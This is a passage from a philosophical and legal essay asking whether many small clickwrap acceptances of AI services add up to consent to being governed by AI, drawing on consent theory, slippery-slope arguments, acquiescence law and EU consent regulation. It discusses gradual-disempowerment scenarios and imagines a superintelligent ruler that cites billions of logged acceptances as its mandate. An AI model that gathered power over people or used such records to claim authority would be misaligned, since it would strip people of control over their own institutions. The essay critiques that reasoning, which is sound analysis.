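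Finally, a take-it-or-leave-it offer is a poor way for equals to settle the rules they share, because the user has no part in deciding them.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is sceptical that better information, perhaps from a loyal AI agent that explained every term, would solve the problem, though he doesn't rule it out. The renters' case gives reason for doubt, because all of them understood the system, yet the 500 still had no say and the late joiners still had no real alternative. Better information would make each person's consent for herself more genuine, which is worth having, but it can't give her the right to consent for others.

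This objection still allows people to agree to purchases that affect others, as almost all purchases do. A woman can agree to buy a car even though her neighbours will breathe its fumes, because her agreement only has to settle matters between her and the seller, and pollution laws protect the neighbours. The company could similarly cite the renters' consent to justify scoring them, but that consent doesn't justify its power over everyone who rents.

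Elections also bind people who voted against the winner, so authority can't require every affected person to agree. Lazar answers that these voters could take part in the decision on equal terms. He thinks the community must authorise governing power through democratic procedures, and that this authorisation covers people who could have voted but didn't. The renters had no common decision to take part in. Each accepted or refused a private offer, and the result depended on what the others did.

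Lazar does give silence some weight. If people can resist a ruler without much personal sacrifice and choose not to, he thinks their choice implies some endorsement and can help give the ruler authority. This is close to Simmons's view that people must be able to object without sacrificing too much.

AI may remove the opportunity to disobey, however. Lazar imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can steal, send a banned message or stage a protest the designers don't want. Cars could work similarly. A driver who keeps to a speed limit of 55 when she could exceed it shows that she is at least willing to go along with the law. If her car's software won't let it go any faster, we can't tell from her perfect record what she thinks of the limit or of whoever set it.

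### Legitimate or only believed to be

Philosophers usually call a government legitimate if it has a right to rule, while many sociologists call it legitimate if the governed believe it has that right. Abiri uses the word in the sociologists' sense, and argues that a well-behaved AI system could still face a crisis if the public didn't accept that it was entitled to its power.

Either authorisation or a record of it can exist without the other. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 residents at random to fine people for dropping litter, but tells only the people it has picked and keeps no record. One of them orders a stranger to pick up some rubbish. The town did choose her, but she can't show this to anyone, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to give her authority has failed. A company with billions of logged clicks could produce excellent records, but the people who clicked never authorised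 it to govern.

Such records could still persuade the public. Abiri reviews research on "thin" legality, the outward forms of law such as published rules and consistent procedures. A study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang found that thin legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies, even censorship of online speech, seem more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment, such as letting people have their say, had a larger effect.

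Terms of service share many of the outward forms of law. They are public documents with numbered clauses and dates, and companies can show when each user accepted them. Abiri thinks legal forms can make power over AI seem more legitimate even before the public has any part in writing the rules. But he also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation displays policies and procedures that hardly restrain it.

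People may also be too ready to believe that others have consented. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found that most laypeople think a person can consent even when someone has deceived her about what she is agreeing to, a view that contradicts most philosophical theories of consent. People who hear that a billion users clicked "I agree" may accept that all of them consented, even if they also hear that the terms were misleading.

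A record of consent or refusal may not come from the person it describes. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined websites' instructions to companies that collect text for training AI. On two national lists of sites, about three quarters of the recorded refusals came from one setting that a single online-shop platform had switched on by default. This default may well have protected shop owners who would never have thought about it. But someone who only counted the refusals would conclude that thousands of shopkeepers had objected to AI training, when many of them may have made no decision. Counting acceptances can mislead in the same way.

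A false belief of this kind could sustain itself. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, notes that people obey governments partly from fear and habit and partly because they think the government has a right to their obedience. If Dana believes that everyone else has agreed to an AI system's decisions, she may see no point in objecting. The company can then count her silence as further agreement, and her neighbours may infer from it, as she did from theirs, that everyone else has agreed. Even if a poll found that most people considered the system legitimate, establishing whether they had consented would still require asking what they knew and whether they could have refused.

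### Authority without acceptance

Consent is only one possible source of authority. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed the fair-play theory, which holds that someone who benefits from other people's restraint should do her share. Suppose an AI system manages a town's electricity during a heatwave and asks every household to cut its use at certain hours. If Dana's neighbours comply and she enjoys the steady supply without cutting her own use, she is treating them unfairly. Some versions of the theory add that she must have accepted the benefit willingly. But she owes the duty to her neighbours because of their efforts, whether or not she ever ticked a box.

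Other theories justify authority by its results. Raz argued that an authority can be justified if people better meet the standards that already apply to them by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. An AI system that was much better than doctors at choosing doses might have this kind of authority over prescriptions, even if no one had clicked to accept it.

Locke would have rejected superior knowledge as a justification for governing adults. He thought parents could rule their children for the children's own good, but only until the children could guide themselves. Dietrich defends him with the example of a smoker who ignores well-known risks to his health but can still run his own life, so other people have no right to take it over. On this view, a superintelligent system that knew better than everyone about nearly everything would still need people's agreement to govern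 them, because its existence would not make them less able to guide themselves.

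## Whether many small consents add up to a large one

The third premise in the argument for AI rule is that consenting to the parts amounts to consenting to the whole. Suppose people had read and understood every screen and could easily have refused. Each acceptance would be valid consent to something small, but it wouldn't follow that together they were consent to something large.

Small consents sometimes add up to a large one. Someone who agrees to pay $20 a month has agreed to pay $240 a year, even if she never worked out the total. But a patient who accepts one drug from her doctor and another from a specialist has not accepted a dangerous reaction between them. When handing over one decision affects how safe it is to hand over another, agreeing to each handover is more like accepting the two drugs.

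### Five tasks, each with the same condition

Dana is thinking of giving an AI system five jobs: paying her bills, sorting her post, choosing the news she sees, managing her medical appointments and pursuing her complaints against companies. She would happily hand over any one of these, provided she or another person keeps the other four. The condition is sensible because the jobs act as checks on one another. If the system only pays her bills, she will still see the letter about a missed payment, and if it only sorts her post, she will notice that a bill never arrived.

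Over two years, Dana hands all five jobs to the system, accepting each handover on the condition that people keep the other four. The system meets that condition while it has one job, but taking a second breaks the conditions on both. By the end, the log contains five acceptances, none of which covers what the system is now doing. A looser condition would only delay the problem. If Dana wanted people to keep at least three of the five jobs, the system could properly do two, but taking a third would break the condition on every job it had.

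A defender could reply that Dana knew about the other four jobs when she gave up the fifth, so she must have dropped her condition. That may well be true if she chose all five herself and remembers doing so. The reply is less convincing if one came with a phone update, an agent accepted another and five different companies run the services. Each company would know only about its own part, and Dana might never have seen a list of all five.

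Courts would probably ignore a condition that a user never mentioned, because the company had no way of knowing about it. This is a good reason to hold her to each small contract, but it doesn't show that she agreed to the combination, which nobody offered her.

### A thousand people who all gain by accepting

Small consents can fail to add up to a large one even when nobody attaches conditions to them. Lazar's example of the renters showed that acceptances can harm people who refused, but they can also harm the people who accept.

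In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, anyone who accepts an AI service gains 10, which could be dollars a month. Each time someone accepts, every member also loses 0.02, including the person who accepts. The loss might come from local offices employing slightly fewer human staff, which makes it a little harder for everyone to reach a person.

A person who accepts gains 10 and loses 0.02 through her own choice, so accepting leaves her 9.98 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 people accept, each loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, for a net loss of 10.

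| People who accept | Result for each accepter | Result for each refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +9.98 | −0.02 |
| 500 | 0 | −10 |
| 999 | −9.98 | −19.98 |
| 1,000 | −10 | – |

Someone who refuses while the other 999 accept does worst of all, so she has good reason to accept too. Each person gets 0 if things stay as they were and minus 10 if everyone accepts, so all 1,000 would have rejected the whole arrangement in a group vote. When they decide separately, the company would still record 1,000 acceptances, each informed and sensible.

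The economist Alfred Kahn described this problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers usually preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, so the railway lost money and closed, although it was the one service they could rely on in bad weather. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his conclusion that a hundred consumers might each choose a small option, yet would have voted against the combined result if asked. Kahn thought consumers could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

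The result depends on the numbers. If each acceptance made everyone 0.005 worse off instead of 0.02, universal acceptance would leave each person 5 better off, and the group would have voted for it unanimously. Nobody knows which version better describes AI services. Everyone accepts in both versions, so the logs would be identical, and a company couldn't use its log to show that people wanted the overall result.

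### Where help turns into rule

An AI system that suggests a restaurant doesn't govern anyone, while one that sets people's taxes and decides their appeals does. Many small steps lie between the two, and no single acceptance marks the point where the system stopped helping and began to govern. Consent could still have run out along the way, just as a man can go bald without any particular hair making the difference. A defender who argues that consent never ran out because critics can't name the acceptance at which it did has the same problem, since the defender can't name the acceptance that gave consent to be governed.

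Gradual change also affects how closely people look at each step. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision a person might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one she opposes. He writes about laws and court rulings, but several of his mechanisms also apply to AI services.

One way small changes can add up to a large one is "small change apathy". People have limited time for politics, so they reasonably save it for big proposals and ignore minor ones. If they think about a minor proposal at all, they may defer to experts or the press. A series of small changes may therefore meet less opposition than the same change made all at once. Volokh quotes a California mayor who supported a ban on assault rifles and told ABC News that change had to come "one step at a time". If people would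 have resisted the whole change, their tolerance of each step is poor evidence that they accept the whole.

Accepting one thing can also lead people to accept others. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of an article republished on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, describes an "is-ought heuristic", by which people assume that an existing rule probably has a sound justification and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justification. Patients at a hospital that already uses AI to schedule operations may be more willing to let AI choose who gets one first. Successive acceptances are therefore not independent judgments, because many of the later ones may reflect the earlier ones.

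An early step can change who is left to object. In Volokh's invented example, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban would lose by 52.5% to 47.5%. The legislature then makes guns harder to buy, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40%. The ban would now win by 53% to 47%, although neither group has changed its mind. Something similar could happen in a benefits office, where the clerks are among the people most likely to oppose automation. Once the office has automated half the work and let half the clerks go, fewer of them remain to oppose automating the rest.

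Volokh thinks many first steps are worth the risk. He notes that small changes sometimes provoke more opposition than one large change, and some early steps make a later one less likely. His argument shows only that a series of tolerated steps can lead to an outcome most people would have rejected.

An AI system's power over a user's decisions may grow without the user accepting any new terms. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only give advice, and concludes that it "becomes an actor at the rate its user stops second-guessing it". For example, Dana might accept an assistant that suggests how to invest her savings. For the first month she checks every suggestion, but after a year of good ones she approves them without looking. The system now effectively makes her investment decisions, although the terms have not changed and the log contains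 only her original acceptance.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how small handovers could end with people losing control of their societies. It starts by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well, and gives two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, so an economy that let its workers starve would soon stop functioning.

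If AI systems can do most of this work better or more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals may worry about a rival that has replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens than states that tax them and often listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could similarly lose less by ignoring voters.

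Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who noticed the problem could reliably use one system to correct another. If workers lost their wages, for example, the state could pay everyone an income from AI profits. But citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state depended less on them. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also spend some of that money influencing the politicians who were supposed to regulate them.

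In this account, people can lose influence without any AI system seizing power or anyone making a foolish choice. As with the invented group of 1,000, each handover can benefit the person or company that makes it. People might even grow richer while their influence shrank, and so have little reason to stop clicking "I agree". Competition also makes it harder to treat the handovers as consent, because a company that adopts AI to avoid bankruptcy has not endorsed a world in which every company must do so.

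Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the forecast too mechanical. He argues that in gradual scenarios technology drives events, and the opposition that large technical changes usually provoke is left out. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. Political movements could form, countries could take different paths, and fear of powerful AI could cause a sudden break in the trend.

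Part of this criticism seems right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail, and they say that nobody yet knows which thresholds matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against treating dependence as disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it.

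Jedlička's criticism makes disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't support the argument from consent. People who organise against AI systems are not agreeing to be ruled by them, and if people don't organise, the reason may be competition or inattention rather than consent.

### What people and governments have handed over so far

In late 2026 the evidence suggested that people delegated a good deal to AI but showed little sign of wanting to be ruled by it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases that might distort a user's view of reality, replace her values with the system's, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

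Some users asked for complete romantic messages and how many hours to wait before replying, and seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. In the ratings users submitted, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. But some people who sent messages the chatbot had drafted later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me", so their approval at the time was a poor guide to what they thought afterwards.

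The same ratings data showed an apparent rise in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The mix of users who send feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust the chatbot more. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, because a chat log seldom shows what the user did next.

Surveys give a mixed picture of public opinion on AI in government. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes another finding from the project, that 37% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. That is a large minority, but respondents were comparing AI with politicians they may have a low opinion of. And while 55% trusted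 chatbots, only about 34% trusted the companies that make them, and those companies also keep the records of acceptance.

A Pew Research Center survey (2025) comes closer to testing whether people who accept the parts also accept the whole, because it covered AI's role in different areas of society. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 74% of Americans wanted AI to play a role in weather forecasting and 70% wanted it to help detect financial crime, but 60% opposed giving it any role in decisions about how to govern the country. At least some people must therefore have accepted AI for the narrower jobs and rejected it for government.

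Growing use has not made Americans more comfortable with AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about its spread in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The Next Web (2026), reporting on other Pew surveys, observed that Americans were adopting AI tools faster than they were gaining confidence in the institutions meant to govern those tools.

Governments are also handing work over to AI, usually without asking anyone to click to agree. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that nearly all member governments have adopted AI. The group sees a shift from systems that support decisions to systems that act, and warns that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for controlling them.

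The United Arab Emirates has the most far-reaching stated plans. In April 2026 its cabinet announced a target of moving half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Officials may keep more control than the announcement suggests. But the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they make the change, which gives them the kind of incentive that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

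### When long silence creates a right

The law sometimes gives people rights over property that the owner never granted, if the owner fails to object for long enough. Under the doctrine of adverse possession, someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. In American states the period is often between five and twenty years. The occupier must use the land openly and continuously, as an owner would, and without the owner's permission. A similar rule, called prescription, can give people a right of way over a path they have long used.

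These rules protect settled arrangements. After twenty years, witnesses have died, neighbours have come to rely on the boundary, and an owner who cared about the land could have sued. A defender of AI rule could argue that an AI's power over people's affairs can become settled in the same way. If hospitals, banks and courts have depended on an AI system for decades, and nobody has challenged it, removing it might do great damage.

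But the comparison works against a company that relies on consent. A tenant who has rented a house for fifty years doesn't become its owner, because he lives there with permission. If Dana's clicks gave the AI system permission, its position is like the tenant's, and the company can't use its log of permissions to prove that it acquired a right by acting without permission. If the clicks didn't give permission, the company has no consent to cite.

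The law now also relies less on silence alone. Since 2003, someone who has occupied registered land in England for ten years must apply to the land registry to claim ownership, and the registry notifies the owner. An owner who objects usually gets two more years to remove the occupier. An AI system that held power under a similar rule would have to tell people that it claimed a right to govern them and give them time to end the arrangement.

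States can lose rights through silence too. The International Court of Justice (1962) had to decide whether the temple of Preah Vihear belonged to Cambodia or Thailand. A 1904 treaty between Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ran Cambodia's foreign relations, placed the border along the watershed of a mountain range. Siam lacked the means to survey the area, so it asked French officers to draw the maps. Siam received the maps in 1908, and one put the temple on the Cambodian side.

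The joint border commission never approved that map, and the Court accepted that it wasn't initially binding. But the French distributed about 160 sets of the maps, fifty of them to Siam. Siam's interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies. In 1930 a French official formally received Damrong at the temple, and Siam didn't react. A Thai survey in 1934–35 found that the map didn't follow the watershed, yet in 1937 Thailand's own survey department published a map that still showed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand didn't query the map until 1958.

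In *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Merits)*, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the temple was in Cambodian territory. In the judges' view, Thailand had acquiesced by failing to object. They relied on an old maxim that someone who stays silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and could have. The court's summary of the judgment adds that France and Cambodia had relied on Thailand's acceptance, and that Thailand had enjoyed the benefits of the treaty for fifty years.

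One part of the ruling helps defenders of unread terms. Thailand argued that it had accepted the map by mistake because it believed the line followed the watershed. The Court replied that Thailand had accepted the map without investigating it and so couldn't rely on the error. A company could make the same reply to a customer who never opened the link to the terms.

But Siam was much better placed to object than such a customer is. The map showed the claim openly, with the temple marked on one side of the line. Siam had a foreign minister and a survey department responsible for its borders, and they had few maps to check. It also had obvious chances to protest, particularly when it negotiated treaties with France in 1925 and 1937. By contrast, no standard term displays a claim to govern, a user faces hundreds of documents, and she can usually object only by leaving the service. Users also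 have no representative who could speak or stay silent on behalf of them all.

The comparison would be much closer if a company did announce such a claim and a national parliament debated it, understood it and took no action against it for decades. The parliament's silence might then count as acquiescence, and the individual clicks would add very little.

### Learning step by step and approving later

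Many small decisions could add up to a better-informed choice than a single referendum. If people were asked today whether AI should run the health service, they would mostly be guessing. A country that lets AI schedule appointments, studies the results and then lets it read scans will know much more when it considers the next step, and it can stop if things go badly.

That is a good argument for trials, but it works only if people learn about the combined effects as well as their own part. Each member of the invented group sees her gain of 9.98 and might never trace the costs to the service. People must also be able to go back, which becomes hard once the clerks have left and nobody remembers how to do their jobs. A good record in small tasks is also limited evidence about how a system would use powers it has never held.

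Defenders can also point out that consent may come later. In many legal systems, someone who signs a contract as a child can cancel it, but if she carries on with it as an adult, she ratifies it and it binds her. In the same way, people who drifted into relying on AI might eventually realise what had happened, consider the alternatives and decide to keep relying on it.

Later ratification is probably the best argument that many small consents can add up to a large one. It doesn't require the early clicks to have been informed, and it matches how people come to accept many institutions they never chose. American courts generally require someone who ratifies a deal to know the important facts, so continuing to use AI systems would count as ratification only if people knew roughly what the systems decided, who controlled them and what it would take to replace them.

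Knowledge alone doesn't solve the problem of the 1,000. Suppose they all learn the figures after accepting. Each has a net loss of 10, but anyone who cancels on her own gives up 10 and saves only 0.02, so her net loss grows to 19.98. They therefore all continue in an arrangement that every one of them would vote to end, and their continued use can't ratify it. They would need a way to decide together, and if they then voted to keep the service, their consent would come from that vote.

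### If nobody needs a mandate

Another objection is that focusing on apparent consent misses the danger. AI systems may gather power because they are cheap and useful, without anyone claiming a right to it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while the real decisions move elsewhere. No one would need a record of acceptances to justify that shift. The UAE's plan came from its cabinet, and the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain even without clickwrap agreements.

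The objection is right about causes. Better consent screens wouldn't stop a company from replacing its managers with AI or a state from automating its army. Someone who wants to prevent disempowerment should probably worry more about competition and political control than about how consent screens are worded.

Apparent consent matters more once people object. A record of it may help someone keep power even if it did little to create that power. If Jedlička is right to expect conflict over AI, the organisations that operate powerful systems will have to justify keeping them, and "you agreed to this" is an easy answer. OpenAI has already used a version of it in court against Amargo Couture. The answer also makes criticism harder, as Bietti warned.

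### A ruler with forty billion acceptances

Suppose that in 2045 a superintelligent system sets taxes, allocates hospital beds and decides appeals against its own decisions. A citizen asks what gives it the right to do this, and it cites 40 billion logged acceptances, an average of five for each of eight billion people.

Adding more acceptances doesn't widen what any of them covers. A bus company doesn't gain the right to tax its passengers by selling 40 billion tickets. Most of the entries in the log would concern a phone, an email account or a shop. Many people would have accepted on the assumption that humans still ran the courts and hospitals, and others because everyone around them had. AI agents, perhaps including early versions of the system that now cites these acceptances, would have made some of them.

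The ruler could give a better answer by pointing to what people did after they knew about its power. Suppose it openly claimed authority in 2035, and elected legislatures debated the claim and could have replaced it without undue difficulty until 2040. If they kept it for those five years, that would be some evidence of acquiescence, and a vote to keep it would be better evidence. Either would come from bodies that could speak for their citizens and wouldn't depend on the 40 billion clicks.

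Anything people accepted after 2040 would count for much less as consent, because they could no longer replace the system and their silence could mean either support or resignation. If the earlier vote gave the system authority for a limited time, or on condition that people could take it back, that authority would have ended when they lost the means to do so. The citizen who objects in 2045 can appeal only to the system itself, and if she goes to hospital the next day, the system will record her visit as another acceptance.

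## What would make acceptance a better guide to consent

The citizen of 2045 had no way to refuse, so her hospital visit was no evidence of what she wanted. People who use ordinary AI services have more choice than she did, and changes in the law could make their acceptance better evidence of consent or limit what companies can do when it is poor evidence. The right change depends on what went wrong. A clearer notice would have helped Skaggs, but it wouldn't help an employee who understands the terms and has to use the software anyway.

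### Four duties for a weak consent

Solove doubts that people can learn enough to give informed consent to most uses of their data, so he concentrates on what a click allows a company to do. Under his proposal, a company could still act on weak consent, but only if it met four duties.

The duty to obtain consent appropriately requires companies to match the method to the risk. A posted notice may be enough for a trivial use, but a riskier use calls for an opt-in, and the riskiest uses call for a warning or an enforced pause. Companies may not use tricks at any level of risk.

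The duty to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations makes consent invalid for uses that people had no good reason to expect. Suppose a company starts training AI on its customers' data and adds a sentence about this to its privacy notice. If customers couldn't reasonably have expected the training, Solove would give the sentence no effect, even if every customer ticked a box beside it.

The duty of loyalty requires the company to put its users' interests ahead of its own. Solove thinks the duty would invalidate mandatory arbitration clauses if the arbitration reduced consumers' rights or power.

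Under the duty to avoid unreasonable risk, consent fails if the use could do unreasonable harm to the person or to society. People may still take risks, even foolish ones. As Solove points out, someone can agree to become a firefighter or buy unhealthy food, but can't agree to buy tainted food.

Dana's fitness service could therefore use her attendance record to suggest classes. It couldn't sell an insurer a guess that she was ill, because she wouldn't expect the sale and it would probably harm her. The proposal's great advantage is that a court could reach this result without asking whether she had read the privacy policy.

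The word "reasonable" is the weak point, because Solove ties reasonable expectations to social norms, which companies can change. If every chatbot trains on its users' conversations, people will come to expect it, and the duty based on those expectations will protect them less. They would then have to rely more on the duties of loyalty and risk. He also wants companies to remain unsure how far their permission extends, so that they are careful. That may work with a large company, but a small one with no lawyers might avoid harmless uses of data, or not know that the duties exist.

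Solove is wary of improving the consent screen instead. He argues that a documented opt-in can embolden a company to do more with people's data, even if those people clicked only to dismiss the request. The screen would then give the company more power without making anyone's choice better informed.

### Refusing once for every website

The simplest way to handle a user's silence is to treat it as a refusal of any important change. If SpaceXSI wanted to add agent features to Grok, a user who ignored the announcement would keep the chatbot on the old terms, without the new features. Minor changes could still take effect after a notice, so the company wouldn't have to run a dozen versions of its service. Judges would have to decide which changes were major. They could ask whether the new terms let an AI system do something it couldn't do before, or removed a right the user had.

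A protective default won't last if the company can keep asking, as Willis found with overdraft fees. Suppose a website repeats its request every four months to people who have refused tracking, and a fifth of those still refusing give in each time. Within a year, about 49% (1 − 0.8³) will have accepted. Some people would never give in, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the recorded rate of consent would still rise without anybody having changed their mind about tracking.

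A browser signal lets a person refuse once for all the websites she visits. *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) explains the first law in the United States to require browsers to offer one. By January 1, 2027, every web browser must include a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's personal information. California law already requires businesses to honour these signals. An earlier signal called Do Not Track failed largely because websites were free to ignore it.

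The new signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it wouldn't stop an AI company from training on its own users' chats or switching on an assistant. Users also have to turn it on themselves. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) quotes the requirement that the setting be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", but given the evidence on defaults, many people who would like it will probably never look for it.

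The browser company isn't liable if a website ignores the signal, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That is fair, but regulators will have to catch the websites that ignore it.

Solove doubts that software can make privacy decisions well, because the right choice depends on the situation. A person may want to share her location with a map app but not with a game. He does accept that a blanket refusal is easy to automate. This is a good reason to use automated signals to refuse and to be much more cautious about automated consent. As with shopping agents, a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than mistaken consent.

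### Cookie banners and the Digital Fairness Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar signal as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to obey privacy choices sent by browsers. White quotes the Commission's aim, to "limit consent fatigue", in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In June, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported that member states wanted to delete the proposal after intensive lobbying.

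Nineteen digital-rights groups asked EU lawmakers in September to keep a fix for cookie banners, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. They wanted signals that were binding for each company and each purpose, according to Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (2026). That would partly answer Solove's worry, since a user could give consent for a map and refuse it for a game.

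On October 21, the member states' governments agreed a position in the Council of the EU that leaves out the browser signal. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), websites would not need consent for six listed purposes, such as measuring the audience of advertisements that depend only on the page being read. After a refusal, a website would have to wait at least four months before asking again.

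Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, adds that visitors would be able to refuse with one click, and that the Commission had proposed a six-month wait. If a fifth give in each time, that wait would reduce the share who accept within a year from 49% to 36%. The Council would also confirm in law that companies can rely on legitimate interest instead of consent to train AI on personal data, though people would keep a right to object.

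None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate. Member states would have another 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law.

The Council's list of exemptions addresses a common objection to stronger consent rules, which is that people think less about each question when they are asked more of them. Anthropic's testers, for instance, refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in it. A law that requires consent for every harmless cookie uses up attention people might need when they are asked to hand over their medical records.

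But asking less often also has risks. The US Video Privacy Protection Act once required a video service to get a customer's consent for each film it disclosed. Netflix lobbied for a change, and in 2012 Congress allowed one consent to cover everything a customer watched for two years. Solove cites William McGeveran's argument that some friction is useful here. Someone asked about a particular film may notice that she would rather not tell her friends about it. It is probably sensible to drop requests for harmless uses and keep separate requests for the few that could do serious harm.

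The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11, addresses how companies ask for consent. It would prohibit traders from designing online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would list designs that are always unlawful. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that a similar ban now applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by other EU laws. The Commission could add designs to the list and, in the largest cases, fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the act entered into force.

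Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that one clause of the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". European law already forbids unfair practices that distort such decisions, so a company that misled people into staying could break the law even if it had won their original subscriptions honestly. The clause doesn't make staying count as consent to new terms. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents.

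The Commission chose an opt-out for addictive features such as endless scrolling. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, wants these features off by default. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said many adults like some of them, such as the daily streaks in language apps, and should be able to choose. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears the choice will turn into another stupid cookie banner. Barley's version seems less likely to produce one, because features that are off until someone looks for them would need no banner.

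### Making it cheaper to leave

Clear notice and a protective default do little for someone who finds it too expensive to leave. In the earlier example, Dana put up with terms that cost her $60 a year because switching assistants would have cost her $150. If she could move her conversations and instructions in an afternoon, switching might cost $30. She would recover that in six months, which would give her a good reason to leave. If she knew about the new terms and stayed anyway, the company could more plausibly say she didn't mind them much.

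The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the data they have provided in a format that other software can process and, where technically feasible, have one company send it directly to another. But the right applies only when a company uses the data on the basis of consent or a contract, and it generally excludes conclusions the company has drawn. Dana could take her messages, but perhaps not the profile that made the assistant's answers useful. An assistant's records also contain other people's emails and secrets, so making transfers easy requires good checks on who is asking for them.

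Portability has worked in simpler markets. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007), Brian Viard studied the effect of letting American businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone company. AT&T reduced its margins on toll-free contracts, even though the market was growing quickly and it already had new customers to compete for. Moving an assistant's memory is harder than moving a phone number, but the result suggests that easier switching can benefit even customers who stay.

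Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* reports that the act would also make digital contracts easier to cancel. That would help people who want to leave a service altogether, but many would rather keep their word processor and remove only the AI.

Acceptance would be a better guide to consent if companies offered a working version without the AI feature as openly as the version with it. Microsoft's Classic plans were such a version, but the Australian regulator alleges that the company hid them. If both plans had appeared side by side in the renewal email, choosing the one with Copilot would have been decent evidence that a customer wanted it.

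The price of the alternative matters too. In November 2023 Meta offered European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between being tracked for advertising and paying for a subscription that started at €9.99 a month. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to offer an equivalent service that used less personal data. Companies may reasonably charge for a version that costs them more to provide or earns them less. But if a benefits office or a school offers an alternative to AI, that alternative should be free, because the people who depend on it can't go elsewhere.

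### Rights that a click can't give away

Some permissions are too dangerous to leave to a standard form, however well a company designs it. A right is inalienable if its holder can't sell or waive it. An adult can decline to vote, for example, but can't sell her vote, and a contract to sell it is void even if she understood the terms and got a good price. Pasquale would treat human judgment in serious benefits cases in much the same way.

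The usual objection is that this is paternalistic. If a competent woman would rather have $20 a month than a hearing, it isn't obvious why officials should overrule her. Solove keeps a place for consent in privacy law for a similar reason.

At least two replies don't depend on thinking people foolish. One is that each waiver of the right to go to court can slightly harm people who never signed one. Solove cites Radin's warning that if enough consumer disputes go to secret arbitration, courts will stop producing the precedents that other consumers rely on.

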